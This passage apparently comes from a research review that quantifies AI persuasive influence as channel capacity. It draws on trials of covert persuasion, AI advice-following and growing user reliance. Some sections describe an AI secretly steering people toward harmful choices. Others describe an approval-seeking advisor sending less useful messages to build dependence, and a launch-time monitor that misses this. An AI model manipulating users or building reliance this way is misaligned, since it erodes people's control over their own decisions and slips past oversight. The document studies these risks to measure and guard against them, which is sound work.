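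With so few data points, a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected, especially since the eight strategies differed by only 7.5 percentage points in their effect on signing. But the pattern has a plausible explanation. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for getting signatures. An analyst who used opinion surveys to pick the most influential messages could therefore pick the wrong ones for estimating influence over actions.

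Hypothetical choices fall somewhere between opinions and actions. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 participants discuss imaginary financial or emotional decisions with an AI. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Some talked to an assistant that tried to help, and others to one that secretly tried to steer them toward a harmful option. In the emotional decisions, 42.3% of choices shifted to a harmful option with the manipulative assistant, compared with 12.8% with the helpful one.

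For the financial decisions, the abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, but the results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%. The gap is 26.5 points using the abstract's figures, which makes the minimum capacity 0.05 bits, and 33.1 points using those in the results section, which makes it 0.08 bits. A third assistant, which had a list of established manipulation tactics as well as a hidden aim, did about as well as the one with only a hidden aim.

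Both kinds of assistant advised on the decision itself, so the gap between their results includes the good done by one as well as the harm done by the other. This makes it better suited to estimating capacity than a comparison with a neutral chat. But participants had nothing to lose by choosing badly, which may have made them easier to sway.

For a yes/no outcome, a gap of g between two messages gives a capacity of at least 1 − h((1 − g)/2) bits. The capacity is exactly that if the two probabilities lie equally far above and below one half, and higher otherwise. The table applies this formula to the measured gaps, ignoring sampling error:

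| Outcome | Messages compared | Gap (points) | Minimum capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated support for monthly payments | Eight weeks of covert argument or an ordinary chatbot | 1 | 0.00007 |
| Stated support for monthly payments | One open conversation or a neutral chat | 21 | 0.032 |
| Hypothetical emotional decisions | A manipulative or a helpful assistant | 29.5 | 0.064 |
| Real petition signatures, first experiment | A persuasive or a neutral chat | 12.8 | 0.012 |
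| Real petition signatures, second experiment | A persuasive or a neutral chat | 19.7 | 0.028 |

Signing a petition takes little effort. None of these trials shows how far an AI could move people to do something that requires sacrifice, such as leaving a job.

### Following personal advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the United Kingdom talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The share was still above 60% for advice that an automated grader rated as high-stakes.

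These percentages can't be used directly in a response model because the experiment randomized the subject of the conversation and some features of the AI, but not what the AI recommended. If three quarters of people did whichever of two opposite things the AI suggested, the capacity would be 1 − h(0.25), or about 0.19 bits. But if the AI mostly suggested what people already wanted to do, three quarters could follow its advice even if the capacity were close to 0, as in the example of the echoing AI.

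People were more likely to follow advice they had rated as surprising, which is some evidence against pure echoing. However, this is only a correlation, and it relies on people's own reports of whether they followed the advice. A direct test would randomly assign which of two reasonable options the AI recommends and check what people do.

The experiment randomized whether the AI had personal information about the user. This information raised the share of users who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, so an AI may have somewhat more influence over people it knows more about.

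### What panels add

Following the same people after a trial shows how much of the effect lasts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, re-contacted participants a month after they had talked to GPT-4o about a political issue and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues had the chatbot present social media favorably to some participants, and about 60% of the resulting effect remained three weeks later.

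| Outcome | Time since conversation | Share of effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Views on social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Opinions on British political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Opinions on British policy proposals | 10 months (median) | 14% |
| Charitable donations | 4.5 months | Not detectable |

These figures come from different conversations and models, but they suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If the effect shrank by 60% every month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months, not 14%. An analyst with a single follow-up shouldn't assume a constant rate of decay. Bits scale with the square of the effect, so if 40% of the effect remains after a month, only about 16% of the bits do.

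The donation result concerns a later decision about a new £1 bonus. Even if the conversation no longer affected people's later choices, those who gave more in the original experiment had already given that money. An effect on an action can therefore matter long after the change in attitude has faded.

Panels also show the effects of repeated exposure. In the covert persuasion trial, weekly surveys found no sign that the effect built up over time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long trial of an AI that sought a relationship with its users. People felt better after talking with it than after talking with an AI that avoided closeness, but its effect on mood shrank by 0.12 points per session. According to Gausen, people in this trial sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less.

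People seem to become more willing to take an AI's personal advice over repeated conversations. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had people talk to an AI about their relationships on five consecutive days. Their reported willingness to take its advice rose by about 0.08 standard deviations per session, whether or not the AI had personal information about them. The increase was small, and five days are too few to tell whether it would continue, which matters for any model of growing reliance.

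The third use of panels is to find out how people differ. When each person receives only one message, researchers can't see how that person would have responded to another, so an average effect of zero may hide two groups that respond in opposite ways, as in the earlier example. Sending each person several messages in random order can reveal such differences, provided that earlier messages don't change the response to later ones. Persuasive messages often do change later responses, so researchers may have to use a different issue each time and assume that people who are easy to persuade on one issue are also easy to persuade on others.

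An easier method is to record people's characteristics beforehand and compare groups. In the basic-income trial, the open conversation moved people who had supported the policy by 0.42 standard deviations and those who had opposed it by 0.22. Such a difference between groups doesn't guarantee that an AI gains much by tailoring its messages. In the 2025 experiments on political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI information about the person in several ways, which on average added only 0.43 points to the effect. People may differ in ways that the information didn't cover.

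### Dropout and repeated questions

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but dropout can make them differ by follow-up. Suppose 1,000 people talk to an AI and 1,000 to a neutral chatbot. At follow-up, 950 of the first group respond, and 570 of them have acted. In the second group, 900 respond, and 450 of them have acted. The rates among respondents are 60% and 50%, but the first group's respondents may include 50 people who would have dropped out if they had been assigned to the neutral chatbot.

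Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, give a range for the true effect. The analyst removes 50 people from the larger group, first assuming that they all acted and then that none did. This gives rates of 57.8% and 63.3%, so the effect lies between 7.8 and 13.3 points, ignoring sampling error. In bits the range is proportionally wider, from about 0.004 to 0.013. The method assumes that anyone who would respond in the second group would also respond in the first, and the result applies only to people who would respond in either group.

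In the comparison with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues lost 3.5% to 5% of recipients during the experiments, and in two of the four experiments, the dropout rate differed between groups. The AI was still ahead under the Lee bounds. Response rates in the basic-income trial were almost identical, at about 81% in all three groups. Equal rates don't prove that the same kinds of people stayed, so Velez and colleagues also compared the respondents on 20 characteristics recorded beforehand and found no significant difference between groups.

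Dropout is more likely to distort estimates of change over time than estimates of differences between groups. Akbulut and colleagues lost nearly 10% of their participants between the first and last day and analyzed only those who finished. If people who were losing interest in the advice were more likely to leave, the growth in willingness among those who stayed overstates the growth among everyone who started.

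People who never join are a separate problem. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. People who agree to use an unfamiliar chatbot for three months may respond to it differently from those who ignored the email, although low enrollment doesn't bias the comparison between groups.

Asking people the same questions repeatedly can change their answers. Someone who states an opinion every week may think about it more, remember earlier answers and try to be consistent, or guess what the study is about. If every group gets the same questions, as in the basic-income trial, the questions alone can't create a difference between groups. But they might make people harder to persuade, in which case the trial would understate the effect on people who aren't surveyed.

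This problem is more serious in the five-day advice study, because everyone answered questions about the AI after every session. The questions could have caused part of the rise in willingness, and comparing the study's groups would not reveal that effect. Researchers could measure it by surveying a randomly chosen part of the panel only at the end. They can also leave some questions out. Hackenburg and colleagues never asked recipients in the expert comparison whether they thought their partner was human, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones.

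## Reliance on advice that changes with use

A trial measures how people respond to an AI at the time of the trial. If they come to follow its advice more as they use it, a response model fitted to their first conversations will understate its later influence. Oberman models this reliance as ε, the share of a person's behavior that currently follows the advice, and lets the conversation change ε.

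### The model

The paper gives the example of a person who asks an assistant for driving directions. The assistant is usually right, so the person stops checking. A year later, they follow the route turn by turn and couldn't reconstruct it alone. Their goals haven't changed, but they have lost the habit of overruling the advice.

In each round t, the driver is in some state xₜ, such as a position on the map, and receives a message mₜ, such as a recommended turn. The next state has the probability

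p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, mₜ) = (1 − εₜ) T₀(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ) + εₜ D(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, mₜ).

T₀ describes where the driver would go out of habit, and D describes where they go if they do as the message directs. With ε = 0.05, the driver defers to the assistant at one turn in 20 and otherwise takes the route they already had in mind. Reliance then changes by the rule

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) εₜ + η(mₜ)(1 − εₜ).

Here η(m) is how strongly message m builds reliance. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η, and a plain answer may have an η of 0. The factor 1 − ε is how much reliance can still grow, and δ is the share of existing reliance that fades each round. If ε = 0.05, η = 0.01 and δ = 0, reliance in the next round is 0.0595. If η stays constant, ε approaches η/(η + δ).

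A message can make a driver rely more on the advice even when it recommends exactly what the driver was going to do. A safety check that measures only how much each message changes the driver's choice would miss this effect.

### What reliance implies for capacity

Oberman doesn't compute a channel capacity, but the model implies a ceiling on it. Let B record whether the person complies in a given round, and suppose that the chance of complying is ε whatever the message. An observer who sees B as well as the next state X′ knows at least as much about the message M as one who sees only X′, so

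I(M; X′) ≤ I(M; X′, B) = I(M; B) + I(M; X′ | B).

The first term on the right is 0 because compliance doesn't depend on the message. The second is 0 in rounds when the person doesn't comply. In the others, which make up a share ε, it can't exceed the capacity under full compliance. Therefore

C ≤ ε · C(full compliance).

If the person has eight possible actions, full compliance allows at most 3 bits per round, and the ceiling at reliance ε is 3ε bits. Starting from ε = 0.05, with η = 0.01 and no decay, reliance after 100 rounds is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.65. This raises the ceiling from 0.15 to about 1.96 bits, but a model fitted to first encounters would still give 0.15.

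The result depends heavily on how fast reliance fades:

| Decay per round (δ) | Reliance after 100 rounds | Ceiling after 100 rounds (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 1.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.44 | 1.32 |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The person's habits determine how close the true capacity comes to the ceiling. If the driver always takes the same one of eight roads and the AI knows which, it can recommend one of the other seven, and any departure from habit shows that the advice worked. The capacity is ε log₂ 7, which rises from 0.14 to 1.83 bits over the 100 rounds without decay. If the driver's own choices are spread evenly over all eight roads, they hide the effect of the advice. The capacity then rises from 0.012 to 1.26 bits, and the first-encounter model is wrong by a factor of more than 100. The recipient in the opening example, who acts with probability 0.55 or 0.45,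 fits this second pattern with ε = 0.1 and two actions, which gives a ceiling of 0.1 bits and a capacity of 0.0072 bits.

The ceiling does not hold if compliance depends on the message. Suppose two replies recommend the same turn, and the driver takes it 60% of the time after a persuasive reply and 40% of the time after a curt one. Under full compliance, both replies would have the same result, so the formula gives a ceiling of 0. The true capacity is 0.029 bits.

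### When an advisor gains from building reliance

Oberman then asks when an advisor that seeks approval would choose to build reliance. In each round, the advisor can either answer as helpfully as possible, which leaves reliance unchanged, or send a slightly less useful message that builds reliance. The second option lowers immediate approval by c but raises approval in every later round by α for each unit of reliance, because people who rely on the advisor second-guess it less and rate the same answer higher.

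The choice depends on how much the advisor values future reward. A reward one round from now is worth γ times the same reward today. With α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and no decay, sending one reliance-building message at ε = 0 lowers the advisor's reward by 0.1 now and raises it by 0.01 in each later round. The message increases total discounted reward only if γ exceeds about 0.909.

Session length matters in the same way. At γ = 0.95, a reliance-building message in the first round of a 15-round session gains the advisor a discounted total of 0.097, slightly less than what the advisor loses by sending it. In a 16-round session, the gain is 0.102, which exceeds the loss. The best policy therefore never builds reliance in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round sessions, although the advisor's reward is the same in both.

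If the relationship has no end and reliance doesn't fade, the best policy is to build reliance early and then stop, because each further message increases it less. At γ = 0.95, Oberman's formulas give 64 rounds of building, after which reliance stays at about 0.47.

### Why one check at deployment is not enough

Suppose a reviewer confirms at launch that a user's reliance, the probability ε that they defer to the AI's advice, is 0. A monitor then checks that no message shifts the user's behavior by more than the current ε. Every message passes this check, even if ε grows, because a person who defers with probability ε can't be moved by more than ε.

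In Oberman's example, a person left alone always chooses a hard but valuable task over an easy, worthless one, and the advisor recommends the easy one. The share of value that the person can no longer guarantee is then exactly ε. With the same reward as before, an advisor with γ = 0.90 never builds reliance, one with γ = 0.95 raises the loss to about 47%, and one with γ = 0.99 raises it to about 90%. The reviewer saw a reliance of 0 in all three cases. Oberman proves more generally that no bound based only on the level certified at launch, without regard to the time horizon, can rule out a nearly total loss. The loss may still be small in some deployments, but this kind of check can't show that it is.

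Two other safeguards do better. The first is a cap that the conversation can't change, which limits how much control a person can lose from then on. In the example with eight actions, keeping ε at or below 0.2 would also limit the capacity to 0.6 bits per round. But a cap doesn't undo earlier steering, such as a job the person has already left on the AI's advice. The second is to reset the relationship often enough that building reliance is never worthwhile. The theorem assumes that a reset returns ε to 0. Wiping the AI's memory may not achieve this, because the person can keep the habit of following advice.

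### Evidence that reliance grows

Use alone doesn't always increase reliance. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had undergraduates answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations.

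When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, their reliance came to reflect the model's record. Among students who initially disagreed with it, the always-right model persuaded 80% in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth, while the always-wrong model persuaded 56% in the first and 35% in the fourth. Without this feedback, reliance showed no clear trend, and in the fifth conversation the always-right model persuaded 90% of students and the always-wrong one 89%.

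The students were unsure about that fifth question. In a later experiment, the model argued against the correct answer they were most confident in, and without feedback the always-wrong model still persuaded 48% of them. A starting reliance of 0.05 is probably far too low for questions like these, so reliance has less room to grow than the 100-round example assumes.

Jones and colleagues also found that compliance depends on the message. In the first conversations of two experiments, before the model had a track record, it persuaded 84% of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for a true answer and 57% when it argued for a false one. So ε times the full-compliance capacity only approximates the ceiling for real people.

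In Oberman's model, how much reliance grows depends on the kind of message, not on the quality of the advice. The model assumes this worst case so that its guarantees hold regardless of that quality. A forecast of users' actual behavior should also make η depend on how often the AI is right and whether users find out.

Some evidence suggests that the style of the messages matters. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Compared with a neutral AI, one that flattered and agreed with people narrowed the gap between their inclination to ask the AI for advice and their inclination to ask friends and family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The shift came early and persisted, which looks more like a quick jump than steady growth. This outcome measures whom people want to ask for advice, and they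 may not follow the advice they get.

Changes in trust are similarly hard to translate into ε. Velez and colleagues found that average trust in their chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale in the four weeks before their covert campaign. The campaign's effect then showed no sign of building up.

The longest records come from Claude Code, a coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. If this share were ε and did not fade, η would be about 0.0004 per session, far below the 0.01 in the example. At that rate, 100 rounds would raise the ceiling from 0.15 to about 0.26 bits.

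But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and intervening, a change that one number can't represent. Some of the difference may also come from selection, because people who distrust an agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who use generative AI more in daily life rely more on its advice, but here too the reliance may have come first.

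### What the model leaves out

Some people use advice to form a plan of their own. A driver might infer from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead, and then take a third route. Oberman excludes this response, so the model can overstate the person's loss. Someone who learns from the messages can protect themselves at least as well as someone who either follows each message or ignores it. The model can also understate the AI's influence. For example, a person who always does the opposite of the advice has an ε of 0, but the AI's capacity over that person is 1 bit.

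A single ε also combines different kinds of compliance. Someone may accept every route the AI suggests but none of its medical advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Claude, separately grades how much people depend on the AI, let it judge right and wrong for them, and look to it for what to do. Oberman calls the reliance model a caricature but expects the results to hold for other rules in which reliance fades and its growth slows as it approaches its maximum.

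Another omission is the possibility that people get worse at deciding alone. If a driver forgets the way, T₀ itself changes, and neither a cap nor a reset restores it.

### Estimating ε, η and δ from a panel

Oberman's parameter values are illustrations, not estimates from data. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) presents a simulation with its own feedback loop that reproduces known patterns of trust, but it isn't calibrated to measured magnitudes either. A panel could supply the measurements that both models lack.

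To estimate ε, researchers could find trips with two equally good routes and have the assistant recommend one at random. Let d be the probability that a driver who ignores the advice takes route A. Then

p(A | advised A) − p(A | advised B) = [(1 − ε)d + ε] − (1 − ε)d = ε.

The share of drivers who take the recommended route would overstate ε, because some would have taken it out of habit. If 75% take it and habit alone would match the advice half the time, ε is only 0.5. Researchers could observe the routes directly instead of asking drivers. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers* (2019) describes earlier work that used four years of GPS tracks from Kyoto to study where drivers leave the recommended route.

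Estimating η and δ requires repeated measurements and a randomly assigned break from use. Suppose people use the assistant once a day, and the gap between the two groups grows from 5 to 30 percentage points in 100 days. Some users, chosen at random, then stop for 20 days, and their gap falls to 25 points. This means (1 − δ)²⁰ = 25/30, so δ is about 0.009. Fitting the growth with that decay gives an η of about 0.0055. Without the break, an analyst who assumed no decay would estimate η at 0.003. Researchers could also randomly assign the assistant's style to test whether η depends on the message.

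With 1,000 people making one choice each, the standard error of ε is about 3 percentage points. A panel of this size could easily detect growth from 5 to 30 points, but not day-to-day changes.

Asking people how much they trust the AI would be a weaker method. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed 7,200 decisions by 240 people. Each time, the person learned whether an AI had been right, then used a slider to estimate how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases the estimate didn't change. The person's belief may have stayed the same, or it may have changed too little for them to bother moving the slider.

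Biswas and colleagues also show that a short series of decisions can't identify how an individual learns. Each person in their study made ten decisions per task. When the researchers simulated series of that length from known models, their fitting method picked the correct model at most 60% of the time, and as little as 4% for some models.

### Influence is not the same as loss

Oberman considers empowerment as a measure of power but rejects it as a measure of what a person loses. Empowerment is a channel capacity, measured in bits, and doesn't depend on what the person values, so a change in it doesn't show how much worse off they are. In the two-task example, making the hard task a hundred times more valuable makes the loss a hundred times larger but leaves the capacity unchanged. An advisor that always recommends what the person would have done anyway causes no loss, yet it has the same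 capacity as a harmful advisor with the same messages available.

Other writers make related criticisms of using empowerment to measure human power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that the measure doesn't account for people's limited rationality, whether they achieve their goals, or how to combine power across several people. A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, gives the example of a remote control for the universe with unlabeled buttons. Its owner can cause a huge range of outcomes but isn't particularly empowered in the ordinary sense.

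These objections have less force when the question is how far an AI could steer outcomes. The measure ignores values, which is useful here because an analyst can calculate it without knowing what the AI wants or what is good for each recipient. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call empowerment "potential influence". They use a version that lets the agent adapt to everything that has happened so far, and describe it as the most generous measure of the influence available.

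Capacity also limits how much harm the choice of message can do. By the earlier formula for the gap between two messages, if capacity is 0.01 bits, switching from one message to another can change the probability of any recorded event by at most about 12 percentage points. If the event is a missed flight that costs the driver $1,000, the switch can raise the expected cost by at most about $120. The $1,000 has to be estimated separately, because capacity doesn't measure what is at stake.

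## Errors that overstate the capacity and errors that understate it

Errors in a response model can average out in the probabilities but not in the capacity. Take the recipient from the opening example, who acts with probability 0.55 after message 1 and 0.45 after message 2. The true gap is 10 percentage points and the true capacity is 0.0072 bits. If one analyst estimates the gap at 20 points and another at 0, their average gap is correct. But the capacities they calculate are 0.0290 bits and 0, which average to 0.0145 bits, about twice the true value.

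### Why errors don't average out

The cause is that capacity is convex in the response model: the capacity of an average of two models is never above the average of their capacities. To prove this, let a coin B choose model W₁ with probability λ and model W₂ with probability 1 − λ, independently of the message M. As with the ceiling on capacity under reliance, seeing the coin as well as the later state S′ can only add information about the message, so for any mix of messages,

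I(M; S′) ≤ I(M; S′, B) = I(M; B) + I(M; S′ | B).

I(M; B) is 0 because the coin has nothing to do with the message, and I(M; S′ | B) is the average of the mutual information under the two models. Mutual information is therefore convex for a fixed mix, a textbook theorem that *Constructing Privacy Channels from Information Channels* (2019) restates as a lemma. Now choose the mix that works best for the averaged model. Each separate model does at least as well with its own best mix, so

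C(λW₁ + (1 − λ)W₂) ≤ λC(W₁) + (1 − λ)C(W₂).

If W₁ and W₂ are equally likely estimates that scatter around the truth, as in the example of the two analysts, the average estimated capacity is at or above the true capacity. A single estimate can still be too low.

If W₁ and W₂ describe two kinds of people, the inequality works in the other direction. An analyst who pools them into one average person calculates a capacity no higher than the one available to an AI that knows which kind of person it is writing to.

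Because of convexity, analysts who are uncertain about the gap can also understate the expected capacity by entering a single best guess. Someone who thinks the gap is equally likely to be 20 points or 0 might enter 10 points and get 0.0072 bits, but the expected capacity is 0.0145 bits. To get the expected value, the analyst has to compute the capacity for each possible model and then average the results.

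### A formula for small effects

For a yes/no action and a small gap, the capacity is about

C ≈ δ² / (8p(1 − p) ln 2) bits,

where δ is the gap between the two messages and p is the average probability of acting. The formula comes from the divergences in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. When the AI sends each message half the time, each probability lies δ/2 from the average, and the divergence at that distance is about (δ/2)² / (2p(1 − p) ln 2). For answers on a scale that follow a bell curve, the same reasoning gives C ≈ d² / (8 ln 2), where d is the standardized effect, Cohen's d. A d of 0.2 and a gap of 10 points around one half both give 0.0072 bits.

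Capacity scales with the square of the gap, δ, so even random errors in δ that average to zero raise the estimate. If their standard deviation is s, they add s² to δ² on average. A standard deviation of 3 points raises the estimated capacity by 9% when the true gap is 10 points, but more than triples it when the true gap is 2 points.

A simulator that got the gap in click rates between two headlines exactly right would also badly understate their influence if it greatly overestimated how often people click. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) uses randomized tests in which the news site Upworthy showed different headlines for the same article. In one test, 1.20% of viewers clicked on one headline and 0.27% on the other. At these rates, the 0.93-point gap carries about 0.0023 bits, because a click is rare enough to be strong evidence of which headline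 the person saw. If about half of the viewers clicked, the same gap would carry only 0.00006 bits, about one-fortieth as much.

### Effects that are too large

Results from the archive of American survey experiments described earlier suggest that GPT-4's predicted effects should be multiplied by 0.56 to correct for overstatement. A simulator with that error would turn a true gap of 10 points into 17.9 points and raise the estimated capacity from 0.0072 bits to 0.023 bits.

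A correction based on an average leaves large errors in individual cases. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reports that, excluding human effects close to zero, 54% of simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published human effect. For small effects, capacities calculated from those simulations would be off by a factor of more than four. Overestimates were more common, but in one task the typical simulated gap was 0.63 points and the human gap was 1.71. If the answers were equally spread out in both, the capacity estimated from the simulation would be only 14% of the human capacity.

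Asking a model to forecast the effect directly, instead of simulating the participants, may reduce the inflation. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomized trials, and compared their forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended. For three recent models, the real effects rose by 0.86 to 0.90 for each unit of forecast effect. If a model forecast an effect of 10 points, the real effect would then be about 9 points on average, and the capacity estimated from such forecasts would be 23% to 35% too high. The studies tested economic interventions, though, and forecasts of the effects of an AI's messages could be worse.

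These forecasts are also best guesses, which biases the capacity estimate downward instead. After allowing for sampling noise in the trials, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.0145 squared standard deviations. A forecast d of 0.2 gives 0.0072 bits, but if the forecast is unbiased and has that much uncertainty, the expected capacity is about 0.0098 bits.

### Answers that vary too little

Simulated people who agree with each other too much inflate Cohen's d, which makes every message look more influential. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the better general-purpose models reached 53% to 70% of the human standard deviation. Variation this low makes a small capacity look 2.0 to 3.6 times as large as it is. The earlier message that raised average support from 50 to 55 would appear to carry 0.015 to 0.026 bits instead of 0.0072.

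If all simulated people give the same answer after reading the same message, any difference between the answers to two messages counts as a full bit. For example, if every simulated person answers 50 after one message and 51 after the other, a single answer reveals which message the person read. Among real people, whose answers vary, a one-point shift would carry almost no information.

For yes/no questions, missing variation can make a simulator understate influence as well as overstate it. A simulator that always gives the likelier answer turns yes-probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 into a certain yes and a certain no, which raises the estimated capacity from the true 0.0072 bits to 1 bit. The same simulator turns yes-probabilities of 0.70 and 0.60 into two certain yeses, which lowers the estimate from the true 0.0079 bits to 0.

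### Too few answers per message

Even if a message has no influence, a finite sample will show small differences between the people who read it and the people who read something else. Mutual information can't be negative, so chance differences in either direction count as influence. With r messages, s possible answers and n people in total, computing the mutual information from the observed shares overstates it by about

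(r − 1)(s − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits.

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives a short proof that small samples make estimates of mutual information too high. Mutual information equals the entropy of the messages plus the entropy of the answers, minus their joint entropy. A small sample makes each distribution look more predictable than it is, so its estimated entropy is too low by about (number of categories − 1)/(2n ln 2), where n is the sample size. With r possible messages and s possible answers, the joint distribution has rs categories, so its entropy is underestimated the most. Because the formula subtracts the joint entropy, the estimate of mutual information is too high.

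Suppose 1,000 people each read one of 50 messages and choose one of five answers. Even if nobody pays attention to the messages, the bias is about 0.14 bits, nearly 20 times the capacity in the opening example. With two messages and a yes/no answer, the bias is 0.0007 bits for 1,000 people. For 100 people it is 0.0072 bits, as large as the capacity the analyst is trying to measure.

Maximizing over the mix of messages makes the overestimate worse. If 20 people read each of 50 useless messages and answer yes or no at random, the estimate with equal weights is about 0.035 bits. But the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm shifts the weight to the two messages with the highest and lowest shares of yes answers. Those shares typically differ by about 50 percentage points, so the estimated capacity is about 0.19 bits.

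The usual remedy is to subtract the expected bias, but this works only with plenty of data. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tried several corrections on data from neural networks. The correction above averaged 0.114 bits when there were many samples for each distinct pattern and 3.7 bits when there were few. With few samples it also produced negative estimates, which made the failure obvious, while the other corrections failed without any such sign.

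The formula also requires the number of answers that people might give, which an analyst can't determine from a small sample. According to *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015), counting only the answers that occurred underestimates this number, so the correction is too small.

A control with no real influence can reveal the bias. *First-principles prediction of the information processing capacity of a simple genetic circuit* (2020) used a control whose capacity should have been zero. Dividing the measurements into too many categories would push the estimate above zero even for this control. For a text channel, the analyst can randomly shuffle the message labels, which destroys any real connection between message and answer, so any information the analyst still measures is bias.

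### Searching for the strongest messages

When an analyst uses a simulator to find the most influential messages, the search adds an upward error to the estimated capacity. Suppose 1,000 messages all leave the recipient's probability of acting at 0.50, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The largest of the 1,000 errors is typically 3.24 standard deviations above zero, and the smallest is equally far below. The search therefore finds two messages that seem to differ by about 19 points, and the estimated capacity is 0.027 bits when the true capacity is zero.

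This is the optimizer's curse. An option chosen for its high estimate will, on average, turn out worse than estimated. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the problem in randomized experiments, derives it from the convexity of the maximum, much like the argument at the start of this section. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites the 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled only $370 million.

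Real differences between messages make the error smaller but don't remove it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement of the best-looking candidate as

(1 − h²) σ κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the estimates, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the typical highest value among that many standard normal draws, or 3.24 for 1,000 candidates. Suppose the messages' real effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, as do the simulator's errors. The estimates then have a standard deviation of 4.2 points, and h² is 0.5. The highest estimate is about 6.9 points too high, and the lowest is equally far too low.

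| Pair of messages | Gap (points) | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The selected pair, as simulated | 27.5 | 0.055 |
| The selected pair, with real people | 13.7 | 0.014 |
| The best pair among the 1,000, with real people | 19.4 | 0.027 |

The simulated result is twice the true capacity. But testing the selected pair on new people would give half the true capacity, because the simulator's errors also make the search miss the best messages, so a retest gives only a lower bound.

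If the analyst tests messages on people directly, the messages with the fewest readers are the most likely to get extreme scores. *Decision System Engineering* gives an example from schools. Six of the 50 top-scoring schools in Pennsylvania were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as their share would predict. Small schools are also overrepresented at the bottom of such rankings, so this effect can distort both the highest and the lowest scores in a list of messages.

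A search can also exploit systematic errors, which more data may not fix. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate, stable and calibrated on data from randomly assigned treatments. The real outcome is best at an intermediate treatment and zero at the strongest, but the model predicts a high outcome for the strongest. Optimization therefore selects the strongest treatment, and none of the predicted gain is real.

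For a text channel, the equivalent is a message that sways the simulator but not people. This may partly explain why the steering system trained on a fitted network got 76.4% of the network's choices but only 70% of people's. According to *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, ordinary language models playing the recipient can respond too strongly to naive persuasion, and it is an open question whether persuaders that do well against a simulator do equally well with people. *Decision System Engineering* describes a related problem with using an imperfect score to pick the best AI answer. As the number of answers to pick from grows, the chosen answer's score keeps rising, but its real quality peaks and then falls.

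### Pooling people who react differently

Pooling two groups that react in opposite ways hid a small capacity in the earlier example, but it can also hide a large one. If half of the recipients act with probability 0.9 after message 1 and 0.1 after message 2, while the other half do the reverse, a pooled model still gives a capacity of 0. An AI that knows each recipient's group has a capacity of 1 − h(0.1), or 0.53 bits per recipient.

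An AI that can only guess a recipient's group has a capacity in between. If its guesses are right 80% of the time, it can make a person act with probability 0.74 or 0.26, for a capacity of 0.17 bits. At 60%, the capacity is 0.019 bits, still more than twice that of the opening example. So the analyst needs to know both how the groups respond and how accurately the AI can tell them apart.

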